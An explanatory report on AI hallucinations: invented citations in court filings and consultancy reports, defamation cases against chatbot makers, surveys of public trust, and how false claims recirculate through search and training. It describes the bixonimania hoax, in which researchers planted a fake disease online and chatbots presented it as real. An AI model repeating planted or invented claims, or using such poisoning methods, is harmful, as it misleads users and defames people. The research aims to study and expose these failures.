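### Consultants' reports and a book about truth

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report for mistakes, so they are often found by outsiders who happen to know the subject. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

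KPMG's report on AI agents was worse because it made false claims about what named organisations were doing. In *KPMG pulled its AI report*, Constantin (2026) writes that KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said the claims about them were untrue. One passage credited the airline Emirates with a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings on its own. The real Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do this.

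GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, checked the report's 45 references. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, only five led to a sound source. Another 28 were chimeric references, which combined real organisations or articles with altered titles and invented details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to check. GPTZero benefits commercially from such findings, but the organisations' own objections don't depend on its software, since an organisation such as UBS knows whether it uses AI agents to give investment advice.

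Anyone outside UBS would have had trouble checking that claim. A reader who found no press release from UBS couldn't conclude that the claim was false, because banks don't announce everything they do. If KPMG had described unnamed "leading banks" instead, nobody would have known enough to object.

Steven Rosenbaum's book about truth was published with invented quotations, although claims in it had gone to a fact-checker. Confirming that a claim is true does not confirm that a particular person made it. If a book quotes an economist as saying that inflation rose in 2022, a fact-checker can find the inflation figures and approve the sentence without contacting the economist.

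### False statements about people and companies

The person described in a false statement is the most likely to recognise that it is false, but may never see it. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered his children, and he found out because he asked it about himself. According to the complaint that the privacy group noyb filed for him in 2025, the story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Those details could have made the story more convincing to someone who knew him slightly. The complaint relies on data protection law and doesn't identify anyone who believed the story.

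In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling their contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that when they asked why, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The company could trace the cancellations to the false statement because it could ask the customers who cancelled, but it couldn't ask people who read the same thing and never called.

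Wolf River sued Google over its AI Overview in March 2025 and is seeking more than $100 million. The case went back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

In the best-known American ruling on defamation by a chatbot, the radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Walters couldn't prove this, and he conceded that the statement hadn't harmed him, as the Daily Journal explains. The court also counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations, and its warnings to users, as evidence that the company had not been negligent.

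Tedone (2026) says the judgment raises, among other questions, how important such disclaimers are. Some warnings had no effect in experiments, so a court that gives a developer credit for any warning may be crediting one that doesn't protect readers. Wolf River, unlike Walters, can point to readers who believed the statement and to contracts it lost, and that difference could matter more than the disclaimers.

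By June 2026, the law firm Benesch could still describe the early American lawsuits as struggling, in Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026). Since then, one has passed an important hurdle. On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, who says that Google's former chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) makes clear that the judge has not decided whether Google is liable. She only found that the case could continue under ordinary defamation rules. (Starbuck had dropped a similar case against Meta.)

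Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and part of his evidence is Bard's output to that effect. The judge was unwilling to rule out, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, that an AI system could examine its own programming. A chatbot's explanation of its own output can also be a hallucination, so this part of the case looks weak without supporting documents from Google.

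In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable after AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

Customers have an easier case when a company's own chatbot misinforms them. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. Moffatt could show that he had relied on the answer and what it had cost him. The conversation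 took place around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal didn't establish how the chatbot worked, so the false answer may not have come from a language model.

### What a count of cases can't show

All these cases involve errors that someone caught. Nobody knows how many filings or reports contain unnoticed errors, or how many documents people write with AI, so the 2,334 court cases can't be turned into a rate. The errors that people catch probably also differ from those they miss. Six invented decisions in a brief are easier to spot than a slight misstatement of a real one, and a bank can object to a false report more easily than a private person can.

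The number of recorded cases also depends on how carefully people check citations. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs with invented citations in one year and judges notice 20 of them. The next year lawyers file only 50, but judges check every citation and notice 40. Recorded cases have doubled even though the real number has halved. If judges checked less, recorded cases could fall while the real number rose. The lack of a spike in Sobel, Liu and Park's count suggests that the cases in the database, though real, are a small part of all legal work.

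Attributing the errors to AI is also difficult. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and sometimes if AI use was only alleged. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Fake citations also existed before language models. Liu and colleagues mention one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009.

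State v. Smith, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, shows how a case can be treated as an AI case even when it's unclear whether AI was used. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two decisions that didn't exist. She admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but said no one had used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't determine where the citations had come from, because lawyers must check their citations whether or not they use AI.

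A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The tracker's entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved, even though its rules exclude cases where the court hasn't established the origin of a false citation. The lawyer may be wrong, since a colleague or a research tool could have added the citations without her knowledge. Overlooking errors that AI did cause is probably common too, because a misstatement of a real case looks the same whether it came from a chatbot or from careless reading.

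## Surveys of use, trust and distrust

Court records show what happened after a few people relied on false answers. To estimate how many others might do the same, researchers have to ask people what they use AI for and how much they believe it.

### How many people get information from AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. About half said they use chatbots. About four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13% get news from them. Six in ten said they had read the AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

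These numbers depend on what counts as use. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, about 70% of Americans had used an AI tool or chatbot for some purpose, according to Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. That is about 20 points more than Pew found a few months later, probably because the Gallup figure includes other AI tools and people who had tried one only once. Pew's 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable with its earlier ones, because it previously asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them.

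Estimates for health information vary in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found in October 2025 that 22% of Americans got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. By June 2026, 34% told Pew that they used chatbots for at least one of eight listed purposes, such as understanding lab results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The list may have reminded people of uses they would have forgotten, so the rise from 22% to 34% is not a reliable measure of growth. A later KFF poll (2026) is a better measure, and it found that the share using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29%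 in May 2026.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries in the institute's annual survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, while Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

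People also use chatbots differently in different places. In Taiwan and South Korea, the most common use is getting the news. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, many users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable. A hallucination could then lead them to distrust an accurate source or trust an unreliable one.

### How the wording changes the level of trust

Americans who use AI for health information appeared trusting or wary in surveys taken within a few months of each other, depending on the question. KFF found that 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. In the Gallup survey, only 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of what AI told them, and in Pew's October survey, 18% of users called the information highly accurate.

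West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* included "neither trust nor distrust" as an answer, and a third of recent users chose it. If they had all been forced to choose and had picked trust, Gallup's trust figure would have been 66%, almost the same as KFF's. If they had split evenly, it would have been about 50%. The middle option could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two surveys or less than half of it.

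Pew's 18% is lower still because it leaves out people who thought the information was only somewhat accurate. Another 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate, so most users fell in between. Someone who thinks chatbots are usually right but sometimes badly wrong could count as trusting in KFF's poll, pick the neutral answer in Gallup's and be left out of Pew's 18%.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70%, depending on the topic, trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, health, climate change, public services and the law. Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, but less than experts or search engines on most topics.

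However, 93% of these participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. The sample matched the population on age, gender and region, but it came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. The trust figures are therefore likely to be too high for the country as a whole.

In a Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, so the low overall figure mostly reflects people who don't use them.

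A survey can't establish why users are more trusting than non-users. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to try them. People who notice a serious error may also stop using a chatbot, and a survey would then count them as distrustful non-users. The remaining users would look satisfied even if errors had driven many others away.

### What people say about checking and errors

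In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of people in the countries surveyed used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is about 44%. Chatbot users were also more likely than people who use search engines or social media to say they click through to verify the news.

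The real figure may be lower. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, people opened a link about half as often as they reported using the linked sources.

KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about a physical health problem later saw a doctor or other provider, but they didn't necessarily check the AI's answer with that provider. A person with chest pain may follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor without ever mentioning the chatbot's explanation.

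In KFF's later poll, 56% of adults and 69% of monthly users were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few people verify what they read, but it asked about verification only for social media, so the poll doesn't show how many AI users check. The poll also doesn't show that the confidence is justified. When Warren and colleagues showed participants right and wrong answers from AI, the participants rated both as almost equally accurate.

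In the Gallup survey, 11% of people who had recently used AI for health information said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. The same figure would result if 12% received unsafe advice and nearly all of them noticed, or if 44% received it and only a quarter noticed. Some may also have rejected sound advice. Only an outside check of the answers, such as the EBU and BBC audit of news answers, can distinguish these possibilities.

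### Acting on an answer without trusting it

In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, so at least 10% skipped a visit without strong trust. But 33% trusted it to some degree, and they could include everyone who skipped a visit, so the published figures don't show that people who actively distrusted the advice followed it.

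Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a doctor's visit, which seems too high given their own percentages. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If a quarter of them have ever used AI for health information, 14% of that group would be about nine million, and fewer people must have used it recently. Some of those who skipped a visit may also have been right to, since not every symptom needs a doctor.

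The 34% who distrusted the information had still asked for it within the past month. Convenience and cost may help explain why. In Pew's October survey, 48% of users called chatbots highly convenient for health information, more than twice the share who called them highly accurate. Among recent users with household incomes below $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. For people who can't afford a doctor, a chatbot they only half trust may still be the best source of advice they have.

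Other people don't act on their doubts. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners making charts with ChatGPT, one participant said it could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". Participants with such concerns still rarely checked its output. The study was small, but it recorded behaviour that a survey would miss. People may not think of their general opinion about chatbots when they are looking at a particular chart that seems fine.

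### Whether errors lower trust in AI

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn from a chatbot's mistakes and rely on it less. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

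When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they didn't know that the unhelpful assistant had a bad record, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

The researchers chose hard questions, on which students in an earlier test had averaged 47%, no better than guessing. They also told participants not to look anything up. People would probably spot a bad adviser sooner on a familiar subject. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was right.

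Learning that hallucinations exist can also lower trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked 192 users about their experiences, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some had never heard of hallucinations and seem to have lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One user had gone back to "normal 'googling'", while others still used ChatGPT, but more cautiously. Both are sensible responses to an unreliable source. The evidence supports the claim that errors reduce trust in AI when people find out about them.

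### Who gets the blame

Readers who find a mistake in an assistant's answer may also blame the newspaper or broadcaster it cited. BBC research found that people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible for errors in AI summaries, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults, found that people hold media brands directly responsible, though the survey covered AI in the media more broadly.

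It seems unfair for a broadcaster to lose trust over a quotation that an assistant made up. The loss is easier to understand when an organisation has chosen to use the tool. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a research review, cites studies in which even minor errors in AI health content damaged trust in the healthcare institution that endorsed it. A hospital can withdraw its endorsement, but a broadcaster can't easily stop an assistant from attributing a false quotation to it.

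People may hold a broadcaster partly responsible for an AI error without trusting it less. To measure any loss of trust, researchers could show people an AI answer that misquotes the BBC, reveal the error, and compare their trust in the BBC with that of people who saw an accurate answer.

Trust in news is at 37%, its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it fell in 29 of 48 markets in the 2026 survey, according to the University of Oxford. But the survey doesn't show that AI errors contributed to the decline. Nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news in a given week, and trust could have fallen for political or economic reasons.

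### Doubting true information

The broadest worry is that people who keep hearing about AI errors will start to doubt everything, which could do more damage than the errors themselves. Suppose someone reads 95 true reports and five false ones, and becomes ten percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, they will reject 9.5 more true reports and only 0.5 more false ones.

The best evidence for this kind of doubt comes from an experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026). People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when people had written them. Readers may be suspicious even without a label. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they trust AI-written content less in settings where they believe that some of the material comes from AI and some doesn't.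 An online bookshop is such a setting, so readers can suspect human authors too.

These findings show that suspicion of AI can lower trust in accurate material, but not that encountering hallucinations causes the suspicion. Readers may also dislike AI writing because they assume nobody supervised it. People can also become more careful without becoming cynical, as they did after the warning that Nahar and colleagues tested.

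Public figures can exploit doubt about what is real by dismissing true reports as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend", a term they coined for deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings or images. Once people know that videos can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim that the footage is fake.

Chatbots' errors in text could give politicians a similar excuse. If a newspaper correctly quotes a mayor promising to close a hospital, the mayor might say that a chatbot made up the quotation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) found some evidence that such denials can work. They showed more than 15,000 people real political scandals, followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim increased support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but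 was less effective when they had seen it on video. It helped the politician more than an apology or silence did, and did not reduce general trust in the media.

The liar's dividend therefore doesn't depend on deepfakes, and may be larger for text. But the politicians in this experiment blamed misinformation in general, not a chatbot, so we don't know whether blaming a chatbot would be any more convincing than the denials politicians have always made. A reporter can also rebut that claim with a recording or notes of the interview.

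A chatbot's mistakes can also strengthen a false denial. Grok labelled a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire as AI-generated. If a chatbot made the same mistake about a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, the politician could cite its answer as evidence.

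## How a false answer can enter the public record and return

A chatbot's false answer normally reaches one person, but it reaches more if that person publishes it, for example on a blog or in a journal article. A search tool may then find the page and feed it to another chatbot, or a developer may include it in a new model's training data. Either model may repeat the claim to new readers, some of whom may publish it again. The claim now has a published source, so it looks better supported than it did when the first model made it up.

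This has happened by accident. In 2023 the researcher Daniel Griffin asked chatbots to summarise a paper that the mathematician Claude Shannon never wrote, and posted their invented summaries online as examples of hallucination. Sims reports in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that the post influenced search results and led another chatbot to repeat the false information, despite disclaimers.

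### An invented eye disease

The best-documented example began as a test. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, taught students about language models and noticed that few knew where the training data came from. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a case she could follow through the whole system. She and her team invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly turns eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens.

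| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes its first blog post about the disease |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real; the first fake preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article describes the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

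The preprints were full of jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The first preprint, by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), claimed to have analysed millions of images. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The acknowledgements thanked the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and "its work in advanced trickery". Three of the nine references had bixonimania in their titles, so those articles couldn't have been real.

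Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

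She had designed the test around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But developers usually need months to train and release a model, so chatbots that described the disease within weeks had probably found it by searching the web.

At least one paper by human authors also presented the disease as real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, described 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. In a passage about screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and gave a reference. The article was in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, for 16 months before the journal retracted it. The retraction notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), in *Retraction*, gives the reason as three irrelevant references,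 including the one to the fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagreed.

Nobody has established whether a chatbot suggested the reference. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots treat the disease as better established, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she could not check it against a second invented disease that no journal had mentioned. She told SEE Check, a fact-checking site, that people could once check a source by going back one or two steps but may now have to go much further.

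The experiment shows that chatbots repeat a planted falsehood, but not how often they produce one themselves, because people made up the disease. The invented name made the falsehood unusually easy to spread, since every page that mentioned bixonimania was part of the hoax. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have appeared among thousands of accurate pages.

Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void, and a news event can create one. In March 2026, while Google was still rolling out a change to its search rankings, the search consultant Lily Ray found AI-generated articles that already claimed to name the winners and losers but cited no actual sites (Ray, in *The AI Slop Loop*). These claims are a closer example of how a falsehood starts than bixonimania is, because no one had planted them for a chatbot to find.

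### A simple model of the loop

Whether a false claim spreads or dies out depends on how many new publications each publication leads to. The following formula is an illustration and not an estimate:

new publications per publication = AI answers drawing on the page × chance that an answer repeats the claim × chance that a reader republishes it

Suppose 200 answers draw on each false page, half of them repeat the claim, and 0.5% of the people who read the claim in those answers publish it on a new page. Each false page then leads to an average of 200 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.5 new ones, so the first page leads to only about one more in total and the claim dies out. If 1.2% of readers publish it, each page leads to an average of 1.2 new ones and the claim spreads. After ten rounds, each round would add about six new pages.

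Even at 1.2, about 69% of such claims will die out by chance if readers act independently, usually in the first few rounds, when there are only one or two pages. A small improvement in the models can also stop the spread. If they repeated the claim in 40% of answers instead of 50%, the result would fall from 1.2 to 0.96.

Researchers have only partly measured the second term. In NPR's audit, chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the false narratives, but that figure doesn't isolate the answers that drew on a false page. Only AI companies could count the answers that draw on a given page. No one has measured how often readers republish a false answer. Invented references often survive peer review, so some authors do republish them, but we don't know how many others saw such a reference and discarded it.

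Some websites publish text that no person has read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI writes at least part of about 9% of US news articles. If one of the 100 false answers in the first example goes to a website that publishes automatically, the result rises from 0.5 to about 1.5.

The formula also treats its terms as fixed, although they will change as a claim spreads. Ten false pages may compete for the same 200 answers, which would slow the spread. But a model that finds the same claim on ten pages may be more likely to repeat it.

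### AI-written pages among the sources

AI search tools already cite many AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these tools 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through an AI detector. The detector classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

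These figures are probably too low. The researchers also tested the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. Detectors also can't recognise ideas that came from an AI if a person wrote the text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then uses its list in an article written without its help.

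*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what happens when AI-written pages become common. The study collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 AI-written pages per question that combined material from the originals. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten search results. The answers remained about as accurate as before, at 68% to 70%, partly because the AI-written pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%).

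In a second test, Yu and colleagues filled the added pages with plausible falsehoods. With a standard search method, these pages made up about 19% of the top ten results, but the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy fell by less than three points. A model can therefore ignore many false pages when it also has true ones, but in a data void there may be no true pages to use.

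The first test also points to a loss that accuracy scores don't measure. If eight of the top ten pages restate the other two, a careful reader who compares all ten will think ten sources agree when there are only two.

### Model collapse

A claim that reaches chatbots through training takes longer to return. The best-known danger of this route is the loss of true information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had written, and repeated the process. The models lost rare material first, and their output later became narrow and strange. Given a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

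Chance alone can make rare material disappear. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain rare disease. If a model writes 100 texts and mentions the disease at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them will include it. In that case, a second model trained only on those texts could not learn that the disease exists, and neither could later models trained only on its output.

Keeping the older human-written texts changes the outcome because they still mention the disease. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the models deteriorated much less when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows steadily and is ten times as large after ten generations. If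 the new data are added to the old, it never exceeds about 1.6 times its original size.

Developers can keep their archives of human text, so the 2024 experiment is a warning about one way of training rather than a forecast for all future models. But an archive can't correct a falsehood invented after it was collected. One from 2022 contains nothing about bixonimania, so it would not help a model whose only later source on the subject was the hoax.

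### Knowledge collapse

People can also lose access to rare knowledge, even if the language models don't deteriorate. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models a choice between traditional research and AI. Traditional research covers the full range of knowledge, including unusual ideas, while AI is cheaper but mostly returns what is common. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans.

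In Peterson's main example, making AI 20% cheaper than traditional research leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than if both cost the same. "Truth" here means the full range of knowledge, so people can be far from it without believing anything false. The result depends on AI covering a narrower range than other sources and on people being slow to notice what they are missing. If they quickly learn that unusual knowledge is valuable, they seek it out again and much of the narrowing disappears.

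Acemoglu and colleagues reach a more drastic result because, in their model, accurate AI advice discourages the effort that adds to general knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The amount that the next generation inherits follows this rule:

1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + what people add) + change in the world

Suppose the current stock of general knowledge is 2, people add 2, and the change in the world is 0.25. The right-hand side is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the next stock is also 2. If AI advice leads people to add only 1, the next stock falls to about 1.7. Effort is less useful when there is less general knowledge, so people add even less in the next round.

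Whether the stock falls to zero depends on how quickly the burden of effort grows. Acemoglu and colleagues make that burden proportional to effort raised to the power α. The stock can collapse completely only if α is below 1.25, which means that doubling effort increases the burden less than about 2.4 times. If α is higher, a little effort is almost no burden, so people always make some, and a community that has lost nearly all of its stock begins to rebuild it.

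| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge | Accurate AI advice can't make up for the loss of general knowledge |
| People cut their effort sharply as AI advice improves | General knowledge can fall to zero |
| AI adds no general knowledge of its own | Nothing replaces what people stop adding; if AI adds some, the fall stops above zero |
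| People can't fully separate general learning from work on their own case | Advice about particular cases also reduces general learning |

The third assumption is already doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. On the second, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sharply people cut their effort.

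The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. People may have stopped working through problems in public, or may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. If they did so consistently, the mechanism would fail.

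The model also leaves out teaching between generations. Each group of people makes its decisions and disappears, whereas in real communities older people who learned a skill before AI can pass it on. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins considers this a serious omission and argues that including these older people would change the model's main results about stability.

The loss may be avoidable, judging by other models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that itself learns from the population. Easy copying doesn't make the population do better overall, because fewer people learn anything new. The population does better if people work out the answer for themselves whenever a copied one fails. But they have to notice the failure, which is difficult when the copied answer is a plausible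 invented fact.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues find that an AI system that pools people's beliefs can reliably improve learning only if it updates slowly enough. If it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of settings. The result is about beliefs, not web pages, but it gives reason to worry about chatbots that repeat a new claim within weeks.

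### Whether false claims need people who want them

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits misinformation, whereas the loop and the models of collapse start with what AI supplies. The web already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and a small, very active minority does most of the reading and sharing. These people look for claims that fit what they already think, and easily find them. Someone who wanted evidence that vaccines are dangerous had thousands of pages to choose from before ChatGPT existed, and another thousand would mostly compete for the same readers. Better writing wouldn't spread these claims much further either, because people who want them already accept crude versions, and most others prefer sources they trust.

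This is a strong argument, and the formula supports it. A million false pages lead to no new publications if nobody asks a question that draws on them. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, 59% of the web domains cited by the AI search tools appeared only once. Bixonimania spread slowly. Two years after the first blog post, its best-documented effect on the scientific literature was one sentence in one article.

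But the argument is weaker for errors that nobody sought. There is enormous demand for correct diagnoses, and it can lead people to false ones, as when someone asks a chatbot about sore eyes and it suggests bixonimania. They may not have chosen to consult AI, either. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it. Simon and colleagues were also writing before Google put AI Overviews at the top of its search results.

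Demand still limits which false answers get published, because few people have any reason to publish a wrong diagnosis of their own sore eyes. But researchers, lawyers and consultants often need a source for a sentence they have already written. They don't want a false one, but an invented reference will satisfy them until somebody looks it up. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that hallucinations will greatly increase the number of political rumours, but it is much less reassuring about scholarly and professional writing.

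### How Wikipedia interrupts the loop

Wikipedia strongly affects whether a false claim returns, because AI search tools cited it more than any other website in Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit. Its rules require editors to base articles on reliable published sources, which exclude chatbot answers, other Wikipedia articles and websites that copy from them. If an editor adds a chatbot's claim without a reliable source, any other editor can remove it.

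Deleting an article from the English Wikipedia usually takes a week of discussion, but someone can generate a new one in a minute. In August 2025 the site therefore began allowing administrators to delete an article immediately if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and no person reviewed it. These signs include references that don't exist and phrases in which the chatbot addresses its user.

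In the formula, these rules lower the chance that a reader republishes a claim on a website where many other people and models would find it. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) supports this approach with a mathematical model in which people and AI systems write for a shared archive and learn from it. In its simulations, stricter standards for admitting new material prevented most of the downward spirals.

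Wikipedia's sourcing rules work less well when a published source is wrong. In 2008 an American student jokingly added to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence. Bixonimania could have entered Wikipedia in a similar way, because for 16 months an editor could have cited a peer-reviewed article that described it as real. Wikipedia's stricter rules for medicine, which favour reviews over single studies, would have given other editors grounds to object.

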